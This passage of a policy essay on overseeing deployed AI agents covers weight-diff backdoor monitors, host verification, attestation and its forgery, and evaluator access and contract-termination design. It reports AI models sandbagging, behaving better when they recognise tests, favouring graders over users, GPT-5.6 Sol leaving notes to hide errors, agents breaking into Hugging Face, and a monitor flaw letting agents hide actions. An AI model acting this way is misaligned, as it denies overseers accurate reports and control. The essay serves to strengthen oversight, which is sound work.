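An overseer with the weights of both the original and fine-tuned models can look for changes that nobody disclosed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same unrelated text and calculated the average difference in their internal activity on the first few words. When they amplified that difference and added it back into the fine-tuned model, the model produced text resembling its training data. An automated investigator with access to these traces was much better at identifying the subject of the training than one that could only question the models.

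The method worked on models with 1 to 32 billion weights, but mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces. A fine-tuner might add ordinary text for good reasons, such as preserving the model's general abilities, so finding no traces is weak reassurance.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look directly at the numbers that changed. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones in each layer gives a matrix $\Delta W$, which they split into separate patterns of change:

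$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term is one pattern, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. The largest patterns usually correspond to what the model newly learned. While the model runs, a monitor measures how strongly its internal activity matches those patterns and raises an alarm if the reading is far outside the normal range. On models that drop their safeguards when a prompt contains a secret phrase, the monitor stopped up to 100% of attacks without needing to know the phrase, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of ordinary requests. This helps with the problem of hidden triggers, which ordinary tests almost never find, though a fine-tuner who knew about the monitor could try to train the model to evade it.

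Customers of a closed model usually receive neither set of weights, so the host or the developer would have to run the comparison. They would then give the results to the overseer, who would have to trust that they had compared the right files.

### Hosts that serve the same model differently

Two hosts can offer a model under the same name and give noticeably different answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services with answers from the weights that Meta had published for four of its Llama models. Eleven of the services differed statistically. They also released a million answers from five models so that others could develop better tests.

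A difference need not mean fraud, since hosts often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, and they also add filters or make software mistakes. But an overseer who approved the full-precision model hasn't tested the rounded one.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so anyone can host them. It began checking other hosts in 2025 because customers tend to choose a host for speed and price and may overlook differences in accuracy, according to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The check, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends a host a fixed set of conversations in which the model can call a tool, and compares the host's answers with Moonshot's own. It records whether the hosted model called a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's and whether it filled in the request correctly.

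On 15 November 2025, Moonshot's standard service for the K2 Thinking model made 1,958 tool calls and the US host Fireworks made 1,703, about 13% fewer. All the calls were correctly formatted, so a hospital that checked only for malformed calls would have seen no difference. But an agent that fails to look up a patient's record may do more harm than one that produces an error message.

Faults sometimes come from outside the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with vLLM, a popular program for running models. Part of the fix was a newer chat template, a small file that arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. An overseer who checked only a fingerprint of the weights would have missed the fault.

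According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot has since expanded the checks to cover image inputs and long answers, which can expose rounding errors that short tests miss. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before launch, and it plans a public leaderboard. This work is useful to overseers, but Moonshot sells access to the same models and so competes with the hosts it grades.

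Some unauthorised resellers claim to offer closed models such as GPT-5. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three of these "shadow" services, using eight combinations of service and model and four sets of questions. On both maths and science questions, one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

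*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) considers dishonest hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model, or that recognise test questions and send those to the model they promised. An overseer should therefore disguise its tests as ordinary work and send them through ordinary accounts.

### How the statistical test works

A model often gives different answers to the same question, so a single mismatch proves nothing. Gao and colleagues' test checks whether two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

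Suppose a hospital's agent must decide whether to refund a disputed bill. The overseer sends the same borderline case four times to the approved release and four times to the running service. It gives each pair of answers a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, then calculates

$$T = S_{\text{approved}} + S_{\text{running}} - 2\,S_{\text{between}}$$

where the first two terms are the average similarity within each group, counting each answer's match with itself, and the third is the average similarity between the groups. If the approved release grants all four refunds and the running service refuses all four, $T = 1 + 1 - 0 = 2$.

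To see whether 2 is surprisingly high, the overseer pools the eight answers and considers every way of dividing them into two groups of four. Only two of the 70 ways give a $T$ of 2, so if the service hadn't changed, a gap this large would arise about 3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% limit, so the test raises an alarm.

Now suppose the approved release grants three refunds and the running service grants one. $T$ falls to 0.5, and 34 of the 70 divisions give a value at least that high, so the test raises no alarm. But the service might still have changed. If its refund rate had dropped from 75% to 25%, a test this small would miss the change nine times out of ten. With 40 answers from each side, it would almost never miss it. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the text position by position. With about ten answers per question, their test typically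 caught around 77% of the alterations they tried.

False alarms accumulate when an overseer tests regularly. Suppose it tests once a week for 100 weeks with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the operator runs an unapproved version in 10 of those weeks. A test that catches 80% of changes would find eight and miss two. It would also raise four or five false alarms in the other 90 weeks, so about a third of all alarms would be false. Requiring a second test to confirm each alarm would remove nearly all the false ones, but also one or two real ones.

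The overseer needs trustworthy answers to compare against. The easiest way to get them is to save a large set while testing a release for approval, since the developer may later withdraw that version.

### Tying the service to an approved file

Hardware attestation can establish which software a machine is running without relying on its answers. Some modern processors and AI chips have a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A typical check has five steps:

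1. The overseer sends the machine a new random number, so that the firm can't reuse an old report.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software that it loaded into the protected area.
3. That software computes a fingerprint of the weights and refuses to run if it doesn't match the approved one.
4. The chip signs a report containing the software's fingerprint, the random number and an encryption key created inside the protected area. It signs with a secret key that traces back to the chip's maker.
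5. The overseer verifies the signature, compares the fingerprint with its record, and uses the encryption key to make sure that its requests go to the same protected area.

The overseer never has to see the weights, so a developer can keep them secret. But attestation confirms only a model's identity, and does so just as reliably for a badly trained model, so somebody must also have tested how the file with that fingerprint behaves.

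The report also covers only what the software measures. Standing instructions are easy to include, but a tool running on someone else's server is usually harder to include, and the agent's behaviour can change when that tool does. The operator could also show the overseer one machine while serving patients from another. The hospital can prevent this by configuring its systems to send requests only to machines with a valid report.

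Attestation is harder to protect from someone with physical access to the machines. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and forge attestation reports that looked genuine. An operator that owns its machines could do the same, though this would be deliberate fraud. Attestation is therefore stronger when a separate host keeps the machines, as is a lock on unapproved releases.

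### Models that behave differently under test

Even a well-designed test of the right model file may give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, gives this as one reason why testing a finished model is not enough. It adds that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures.

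There is good evidence that a model can behave better because it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as withholding information from users. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate fell when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and rose when they weakened it. Some of the improvement therefore came from recognising the tests and might not carry over to real work.

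Later training may make this worse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in joint work with OpenAI, models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) progressed. A model like that would tend to behave best where it expects a grader. An overseer also cannot rely on an agent's own account of its work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from the user.

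A fine-tuner could also train a model to do badly in tests on purpose, for example to hide a dangerous ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train such models and another try to identify them. The second team couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary models by testing their behaviour. Briefly training a suspect model on correct answers brought out its full ability, but that again requires access to the weights.

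Unlike someone evaluating an unreleased model, the overseer of a working agent can replay real past cases and read a random sample of what the agent did. Real cases are much harder for the agent to distinguish from ordinary work than invented ones are. Sampling won't catch behaviour that occurs only when a rare opportunity arises. The agent's records may also contain private medical details, so the contract has to give the overseer a lawful way to read them.

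The overseer can also use the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, as evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that access to this reasoning helped outside assessors notice deliberate underperformance that the answers alone might have hidden. Signs of a problem in the reasoning are strong evidence that it exists. But models don't always write down what influences them, so a lack of such signs is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

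### What OpenAI lets its evaluators see

OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators are the most detailed recent example of a company negotiating over such evidence. OpenAI listed the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Besides Apollo Research and METR, it chose Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. In July, some of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, and in September Sam Altman had promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access".

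| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish | What OpenAI controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Code, data, checkpoints, reasoning and rewards relevant to agreed claims | Two reports, including the effect of any redactions | Which employees it meets, and what is too sensitive to share |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | In its previous pilot, only a broad summary | The choice of run, and the access and resources |
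| Transluce | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Findings about released models only | Approval of staff and extra access, and requests for redactions |
| Goodfire | Internal models and systems, to monitor training runs | Some findings as the work proceeds | Much of the agenda, since its own researchers are the main audience |

Some of this improves on earlier arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and discussions with its engineers, depending on each evaluation's needs. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the finished model with its reasoning and to a version without guardrails, and it received written answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

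METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, then spent three weeks in July and August testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified the company's fixes.

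The November terms are more open. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can complain to the committee directly.

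Transluce acknowledges that the access still falls well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic made the same point about standards in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had proposed some that month, including continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots last four months with Apollo and six weeks with Transluce.

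The narrow scope may keep the evaluators from firmly answering even the questions they were hired to study. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 4 December 2026). If a model learned to undermine its safeguards during another part of training, Apollo might not detect it.

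OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and it is letting outsiders examine unreleased models that a bank or hospital would never see. But the evaluators have little leverage when OpenAI refuses a request. An overseer with an approval right can withhold approval until it gets the evidence. The contract could entitle the overseer to everything the firm holds about the release, with a short list of exceptions, and state that an unanswered request counts against approval. The contract can't make an operator hand over the developer's training records, because the operator doesn't have them. The third premise therefore holds fairly well for the version that is running and for what a fine-tuner did, but only partly for how the agent will behave.

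An overseer with more access also has more to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An overseer of a busy hospital agent will probably need AI help too. The overseer should at least use a different model from the one under review and have people check a random sample of the results, including cases the AI reviewer marked harmless.

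## Ending the contract at short notice

Refusing a new release leaves the old one running and the same firm in charge. If the firm itself is the problem, the overseer must be able to dismiss it. The fourth premise is that the overseer can do this quickly and cheaply. A contract can grant the right in one sentence, but using it may cost the appointing body more than keeping a mediocre firm, and a firm that knows this has little reason to fear dismissal.

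### Five ways for a contract to end

| How it ends | What has to happen | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal | Nobody approves another term | The renewal date may be months away |
| Breach | The overseer shows that the firm broke a term | The firm disputes it, or has time to put it right |
| Without cause | The overseer gives notice | Exit fees, the notice period, no replacement |
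| Change of owner | Somebody buys control of the firm | Deals that transfer influence without votes |
| Regulator's order | An authority finds a risk that nobody has fixed | Authorities act slowly and as a last resort |

Non-renewal is the easiest option for the overseer, who only has to withhold a vote. But an overseer who loses confidence in the firm in February may have to wait until December. Many commercial contracts also work the opposite way from the fund rule. They renew automatically unless the customer objects by a certain date, so a customer who misses the date is bound for another term.

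Termination for breach works when the breach is easy to prove, such as a missed delivery or an unapproved release. It works poorly for an agent whose behavior is learned in training. Suppose a hospital's agent starts closing complaints that nobody has resolved. The operator has met its targets for speed and volume, and the contract doesn't mention premature closing because nobody foresaw it. The hospital might eventually persuade a court that the operator failed to take reasonable care, but the operator could keep running the agent while they argued. A right to terminate without cause would let the hospital end the contract without having to prove fault.

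Automatic termination on a change of owner requires no decision, but when it applies depends on how the contract defines the change. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and hired its chief executive. The shares reportedly carried no votes. Fund law defines a change of owner by voting control, so a clause copied from it would probably not have applied. Even so, Google and OpenAI, which were Scale's customers and Meta's rivals, reportedly began moving their work elsewhere. An AI contract could also cover large non-voting stakes and the departure of named staff. The overseer should be able to waive the clause, since otherwise a harmless sale could end a service that patients need.

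### What a termination fee does

A fund can dismiss its adviser without penalty on at most 60 days' notice. Externally managed property trusts own buildings or mortgages and, like mutual funds, hire an outside firm to run everything. Most aren't covered by this rule because they fall outside the Investment Company Act, so the trust and its manager set their own terms, often before the trust has any outside shareholders.

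A typical contract lets the trust decline to renew only if two-thirds of its independent directors find that the manager has performed badly or that its fees are unfair. The trust must usually give about 180 days' notice, and the manager can often keep the contract by accepting a lower fee. If the manager leaves, the trust commonly owes it three times the average annual fees. For a trust that pays $20 million a year, that is $60 million. A replacement that charged $15 million would save $5 million a year, so the trust would need 12 years to recover the cost of switching.

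Managers can reasonably reply that they built the business and shareholders shouldn't be able to take it over without paying them. But the fee protects bad managers as well as good ones. It also gives the trust a reason to allege a breach, because a manager dismissed for breach normally gets no fee.

Two Harbors, a trust that invests in mortgages, tried both routes. In April 2020 it announced that it would not renew its manager's contract and expected to pay a fee of about $144 million. In July it accused the manager of breaching the contract and said it owed nothing. The manager sued, and in 2025 Two Harbors settled for $375 million, which also covered a dispute over intellectual property.

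An AI operator may need to recover upfront costs, such as $300,000 spent connecting an agent to a hospital's records. The hospital could pay for that work when the operator does it, or the contract could spread the cost over three years and make the hospital repay the balance if it leaves early. Leaving would then cost $100,000 after two years and nothing after three. A termination fee based on the operator's future income would make leaving expensive for as long as the contract lasted.

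### The trustees who dismissed Navellier

Independent fund trustees rarely dismiss an adviser. Three who did so in 1997 ended up in court (*Navellier v. Sletten*, Ninth Circuit, 2001). Louis Navellier, a money manager, had set up a mutual fund in 1993 and had it hire his own firm as its adviser. The trustees were Navellier, one of his employees, and three independent trustees. His lawyer was also the fund's lawyer.

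In October 1995 the independent trustees hired their own lawyer, who advised them that they needed financial information about Navellier's firm before they could review its contract. They still didn't have it when the contract came up for review at a meeting in April 1996. At that meeting Navellier also proposed merging the fund into another group of his funds, which would have abolished the independent trustees' positions. The trustees postponed the decision. After an argument Navellier walked out, and the trustees removed his lawyer as the fund's counsel.

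Navellier kept refusing to supply the information, and the trustees asked the SEC to help them get it, without success. They had twice extended the contract temporarily while they waited, according to their lawyer in Financial Planning's *Navellier Trustees' Win Could Boost Fund Governance*. On 13 March 1997, two days before the contract expired, they voted not to renew it and hired MFS, a Boston investment firm. MFS agreed to serve only if the trustees would leave once shareholders had voted on its appointment. Navellier sued in April, and the next day the trustees removed him and his employee from the board.

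The shareholders voted on 23 May, ten weeks after the old contract ended, and the proposal to keep MFS fell short of the two-thirds it needed. Navellier would return only if the independent trustees, who had dismissed his firm, gave up any claims against him and resigned. They agreed, and his firm got its contract back.

Accounts differ on whether the trustees had a better option. A lawyer for one of them told Financial Planning that no other manager would take the fund. The court thought the trustees could have hired Neuberger and Berman, kept looking for a manager, liquidated the fund or appointed a receiver, even if they found these choices unattractive.

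Navellier, his firm and some shareholders continued to sue the trustees personally, in what Financial Planning called the first such case by a fund adviser. They argued that the trustees had acted to protect their own positions and had wasted about $212,000 on the shareholder vote. In 1999 a jury deliberated for four hours and unanimously found for the trustees, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in 2001.

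The court applied the business judgment rule, under which judges don't second-guess a decision by people who informed themselves reasonably, had no undisclosed financial interest in it and rationally believed it served the fund. The plaintiffs also argued that a fund may replace its adviser without a prior shareholder vote only in an emergency. The court disagreed, so trustees can plan a dismissal and still use an interim adviser.

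But winning was expensive for the trustees, whose liability insurance had lapsed. The trial judge told the jury that Navellier had breached his duty to arrange the insurance, but didn't order him to pay the trustees' costs. One person close to the case estimated that the costs could reach $5 million, when the fund that had absorbed the original one held only $40 million. David Butowsky, a fund lawyer, complained that Navellier was suing the trustees "for exactly what they were supposed to be doing".

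The trustees' power to refuse renewal worked as the law intended. But shareholders had to approve the successor, and many had presumably bought the fund because Navellier ran it. An AI contract would have the same weakness if an overseer could dismiss an operator but the hospital's managers had to approve its replacement. Managers who preferred the old operator could reject every candidate until the overseer gave in. It would help to name a standby operator in advance and to bar a dismissed firm from returning within a year unless the overseer consents.

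Both MFS and Navellier wanted the trustees gone. A firm asked to replace a rival may not want to work under the people who dismissed that rival, so the contract should bar a successor from requiring the overseer to leave as a condition of taking the job. The appointing body should insure the overseer and pay legal costs as they arise, because an overseer facing a personal bill for millions of dollars may decide it is safer to renew the contract.

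### How outsourced funds perform

Fund companies dismiss outside managers more routinely. A company such as Vanguard may sell a fund under its own name and hire an unaffiliated firm, called a subadviser, to choose the investments. *The Risk of Outsourcing* (Lee, Patel and Venkatesan, 2026) reports that more than 30% of US equity funds were outsourced this way in 2024. The SEC allows most fund companies to hire and dismiss subadvisers without a shareholder vote, subject to the board's oversight. A subadviser is therefore about as easy to replace as an AI operator is meant to be under the design, although a commercial company usually initiates the replacement, rather than an independent overseer.

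The best-known study of these funds is Chen, Hong and Kubik (2011), in *Outsourcing Mutual Fund Management*. They compared the name of each US fund's company with the names of its managers from 1994 to 2007, and checked regulatory filings to see whether the firms were affiliated. This gave them about 14,600 yearly observations of outsourced funds and 37,200 of funds run in-house. For each month they estimated

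$$R_i = a + b \cdot \text{Outsourced}_i + c \cdot X_i + e_i$$

where $R_i$ is fund $i$'s return before expenses, adjusted for the kinds of risk it took, and $X_i$ stands for its size, age, fees and other measured traits. The number of interest is $b$, the difference that goes with outsourcing. It came to between −0.042 and −0.060 percentage points a month, depending on the risk adjustment, or roughly 0.50 to 0.72 points a year. The version published in 2013, with Wei Jiang as a fourth author, is usually cited for a gap of 52 basis points, or 0.52 percentage points. On an investment of $10,000 that is $52 a year.

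Fund companies may outsource the funds that would have done badly anyway. To account for this, Chen and colleagues looked at how many funds a company already had when it launched a new one. Companies with many funds for their size were more likely to outsource the next, presumably because their own staff were busy. Using only the differences in outsourcing that this explains, they found an even larger gap of 1.20 to 1.68 points a year. This works only if the number of funds at launch affects later returns solely through outsourcing, which is questionable because a company with too many funds might also supervise each less carefully.

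In *Outsourcing vs. Integration in the Mutual Fund Industry*, Debaere and Evans (2015) reached a different conclusion. They also found lower returns in outsourced funds, but showed that companies tend to outsource funds outside their expertise. A company that specialises in American shares might hire a subadviser for Asian bonds, and comparing that fund with the company's American ones would be unfair to the subadviser. Once Debaere and Evans corrected for the choices of both the company and the subadviser, the difference in returns disappeared. On this account, the company couldn't have earned more by managing the outsourced funds itself.

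The two studies disagree about whether outsourcing itself lowers returns, and either study's correction for selection could be wrong. Debaere and Evans's comparison is probably more useful for a hospital with no machine-learning staff. The hospital needs to know whether an outside firm would do better than it could itself, and it can't use a developer's own team.

### Whether dismissal improves the work

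Chen and colleagues explain their result by the limited control a company has over an outside firm. The company can't choose which of the firm's staff work on its fund or how much time they spend on it, so it relies more on the threat of ending the arrangement. Outsourced funds would do even worse without that threat. The study measures this by counting fund closures, which leaves out cases where a company dismissed the firm but kept the fund open under a new manager. About 3.4% of outsourced funds closed each year, and about 2.0% of in-house funds. When a fund's yearly return fell by 13.5 percentage points, its chance of closing rose by about 1.3 points if it was outsourced and 0.4 points if it was run in-house.

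Kostovetsky and Warner (2015), in *You're Fired! New Evidence on Portfolio Manager Turnover and Performance*, counted manager departures directly. Poor returns predicted departures much more strongly among subadvisers than among in-house managers. Over three and six years, the gap in departure rates between the worst and best performers was about twice as large for subadvisers as for in-house managers, according to CFA Institute's digest summary of the paper (2017). This supports the idea that customers can dismiss an outside firm more easily than they can replace their own staff.

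It is less clear that dismissal helps investors. Kostovetsky and Warner found no improvement in returns afterwards, though investors put more money into the funds. Arnold and Chambers (2021), in *The More Things Change, The More They Stay the Same*, studied 426 funds that changed subadvisers between 1995 and 2016, and found no improvement in returns, risk or the flow of money. But Lee and colleagues report that a 2025 paper by Arnold and others found that replacing poorly performing subadvisers improved both returns and flows.

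These mixed results may partly reflect luck. A subadviser with two bad years may have been unlucky rather than incompetent, and if so, its successor will do no better on average. An AI overseer could make the same mistake by dismissing an operator after a few errors that any operator would have made. Arnold and Chambers also found that subadvisers who strayed further from their mandate were more likely to lose their contracts. Similarly, running an unapproved release is better evidence about an AI operator than a bad month of results.

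### A threat that encourages gambling

The fear of dismissal can also make an outside firm behave worse. Lee and colleagues studied US equity funds from 1999 to 2024. Their measure of changing risk is

$$\text{RAR} = \frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how widely the daily gap between a fund's return and its benchmark's varied in the first and second halves of the year. A ratio above 1 means that the manager took more risk relative to the benchmark after June. Managers raised risk most when they were close to the benchmark halfway through the year, and this pattern was about twice as strong in outsourced funds.

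The explanation is that a subadviser just above the benchmark will probably keep its contract, while one just below may lose everything. The median subadviser in the study managed only one fund. The pattern remained when the researchers matched outsourced funds with similar in-house ones, though one of the two matching methods gave weaker evidence. Outsourced funds trailed by about 6.6 basis points a quarter in the main comparison (the paper's introduction gives 11), and funds that had sharply increased their risk accounted for most of the shortfall.

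An AI operator can face the same incentive. Suppose it will keep its contract only if its agent correctly resolves at least 90% of complaints this year, and the current release is heading for 89%. A hasty update has an even chance of bringing the result to 92% or 84%. The update's average result is 88%, so the hospital should prefer the current release. But the operator will lose the contract if it stays with the current release, and has a 50% chance of keeping it if it ships the update.

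Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that outsourced funds generally took less risk than in-house ones, and that companies were quicker to close them for taking too much risk. The two findings may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues measured how far funds departed from similar funds over a whole year, while Lee and colleagues looked for changes within the year among funds close to their benchmark. An operator could likewise be cautious for most of a contract but become reckless just before a review.

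Some arrangements reduced risk-shifting. Subadvisers whose name appeared in the fund's name shifted risk about 63% less than the average outsourced fund. Subadvisers located near the fund company, or with several other clients, also shifted risk less. Having more than one subadviser reduced risk-shifting mainly when the fund was underperforming. A hospital could apply this by preferring an operator with other customers and putting the operator's name on the service.

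Termination without cause also helps because the overseer doesn't have to tie dismissal to a single target. It can keep a careful operator that reached 89% and dismiss one that reached 92% by taking an unacceptable risk. This works only if the overseer examines how the operator got its results and the operator expects it to.

### When the law requires a way out

Banks already have to plan for the loss of an outside technology firm. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It covers contracts for digital services, which would normally include a hosted AI model. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a financial company must be able to end such a contract in any of four situations:

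- the provider significantly breaches the law or the contract
- monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter the provider's performance, including material changes at the provider
- the provider has demonstrated weaknesses in managing its technology risks, especially in protecting data
- the arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the financial company effectively

The second ground covers much more than breach. A bank could probably use it if its operator moved an agent to a new base model that behaved differently, even if the contract allowed the move. But the bank still has to give a reason, which the provider can dispute. The Act doesn't give banks a general right to leave without a reason, so a bank that wants that right has to negotiate it.

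For services that support critical or important functions, the company also needs an exit plan that lets it leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to customers. It must identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data, and test the plan sufficiently. Before signing, it must consider whether the provider would be hard to replace. The contract must include a transition period during which the outgoing provider keeps providing the service.

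The authorities can step in if a provider is on the EU's list of critical providers, which includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A European supervisor first recommends changes, and the provider has 60 days to accept them or explain its refusal. If a bank then fails to deal with the risk, its national authority can warn it that a decision may follow within another 60 days. As a last resort, the authority can order the bank to suspend some or all of its use of the service until the risk is addressed. If necessary, it can order the bank to end the contract.

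Authorities must weigh how serious and lasting the problem is, whether the provider acted deliberately, and whether stopping the service would endanger the bank's operations. They must also give the bank time to carry out its exit plan. These requirements make sense when thousands of banks may depend on one cloud company, but they make the power far too slow to use against a misbehaving agent. Authorities might also be afraid to cut off a provider that nobody could replace.

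An AI contract could include a transition period and let the overseer choose its length when the contract ends. The overseer could dismiss the operator immediately or require it to continue for up to six months at the existing price. Fixing the length in the contract would sometimes be wrong, because the overseer can't know in advance whether a sudden gap in service or a resentful operator will be the greater danger.

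### Replacing a firm and replacing a model

The best-documented attempt to replace a frontier model is the US Department of War's removal of Claude in 2026. A memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The department would consider exemptions only for critical national security work with no viable alternative.

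According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one model for another on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on the old one was expected to take much longer. The software around the model also had to change. Palantir's Maven system, which the armed forces use for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* attributed the expected delay mostly to retraining tools, rebuilding connections and revalidating systems, and less to buying a substitute.

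Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Some staff went back to using Excel to do by hand what Claude had done. Others delayed the switch or prepared to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end.

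The department moved faster than Saunders's estimate but missed its own deadline of 2 September. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was about to complete the move for classified work, after roughly seven months. Two weeks later, the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, disappointing anyone who had waited for the company to win (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

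This is one unusual case. The department had enormous resources and other developers eager for its business, but also stricter security rules than almost any other customer. A hospital would have fewer systems to certify and fewer people to certify them. Still, the case suggests that a determined customer can replace even a deeply embedded model within a year, and that 60 days would be far too short without preparation.

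A hospital that dismisses its operator may not have to change models. Several cloud companies sell access to Claude, so a second operator could often run the same version with the same instructions and tools. The overseer would then mostly need to check that the new service matched the approved release. A fine-tuned model can move only if the hospital has the right to use the modified weights and can get them to a host that will run them. Otherwise, a new firm has to repeat the training, and the overseer has to test the result as a new product.

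Suppose it takes 60 days to choose a new operator, 30 to retrain the model and 90 to test it. If the current operator leaves after 60 days' notice, the hospital will have no approved agent for the next 120 days. The operator can work this out too, and won't take a threat of dismissal very seriously if the hospital can't manage without an agent for that long.

The cost of switching lets the operator do poor work without being replaced. If replacing it would cost $600,000 and the contract has two years left, a hospital that cares only about money will tolerate an operator that is up to $300,000 a year worse than the best alternative. If the hospital pays a second operator $75,000 a year to keep a tested copy of the service ready, and this cuts the cost of switching to $150,000, it will tolerate a difference of only $75,000 a year. The standby costs money even if the hospital never uses it,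 but it may pay for itself by making the first operator more careful.

A standby operator that buys the same model from the same developer as the main operator protects the hospital against a bad operator but not against the loss of the model. A standby that has never handled a real case may also fail on its first day, so the hospital could send it 5% of routine complaints all year and occasionally move the whole service over for a weekend. The hospital should also keep enough staff who can handle complaints without an agent, since they are the only replacement that needs no new approval.

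## Suspending an agent before the contract ends

A dismissed operator's agent can keep working until the notice period ends. The argument's fifth premise is that someone can stop it sooner, before a bad decision does serious damage. Suspending an agent stops its work temporarily while the contract stays in force. An overseer needs less evidence to suspend an agent than to dismiss its operator, because a suspension is easier to reverse and the operator's staff are still available to look for the fault.

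### How much an agent can do in 60 days

An agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour around the clock will take 2.88 million during a 60-day notice period. If one in a thousand does some harm, that makes 2,880 harmful actions. A fund manager who makes 50 trades every working day would make about 2,000 trades in the same period, roughly the number of actions the agent takes in an hour. The ten days' notice that applies to some interim fund advisers would still allow the agent 480,000 actions.

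The figure of 2,000 an hour is an assumption, and a single agent may be much slower. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to a Hugging Face forensic analysis reported by The Decoder. That is roughly 290 an hour, or 422,000 in 60 days, so a 60-day notice period would still be far too long.

The number of actions an agent takes before a stop works is

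$$N = r\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}})$$

where $r$ is its hourly rate and the three times are how long people need to notice the problem, decide to act and carry out the decision. Suppose a fault takes three days to detect, an hour to discuss and a minute to stop. At 2,000 actions an hour, $N$ is about 146,000, and the agent takes 144,000 of those before anyone notices. A faster switch would make almost no difference.

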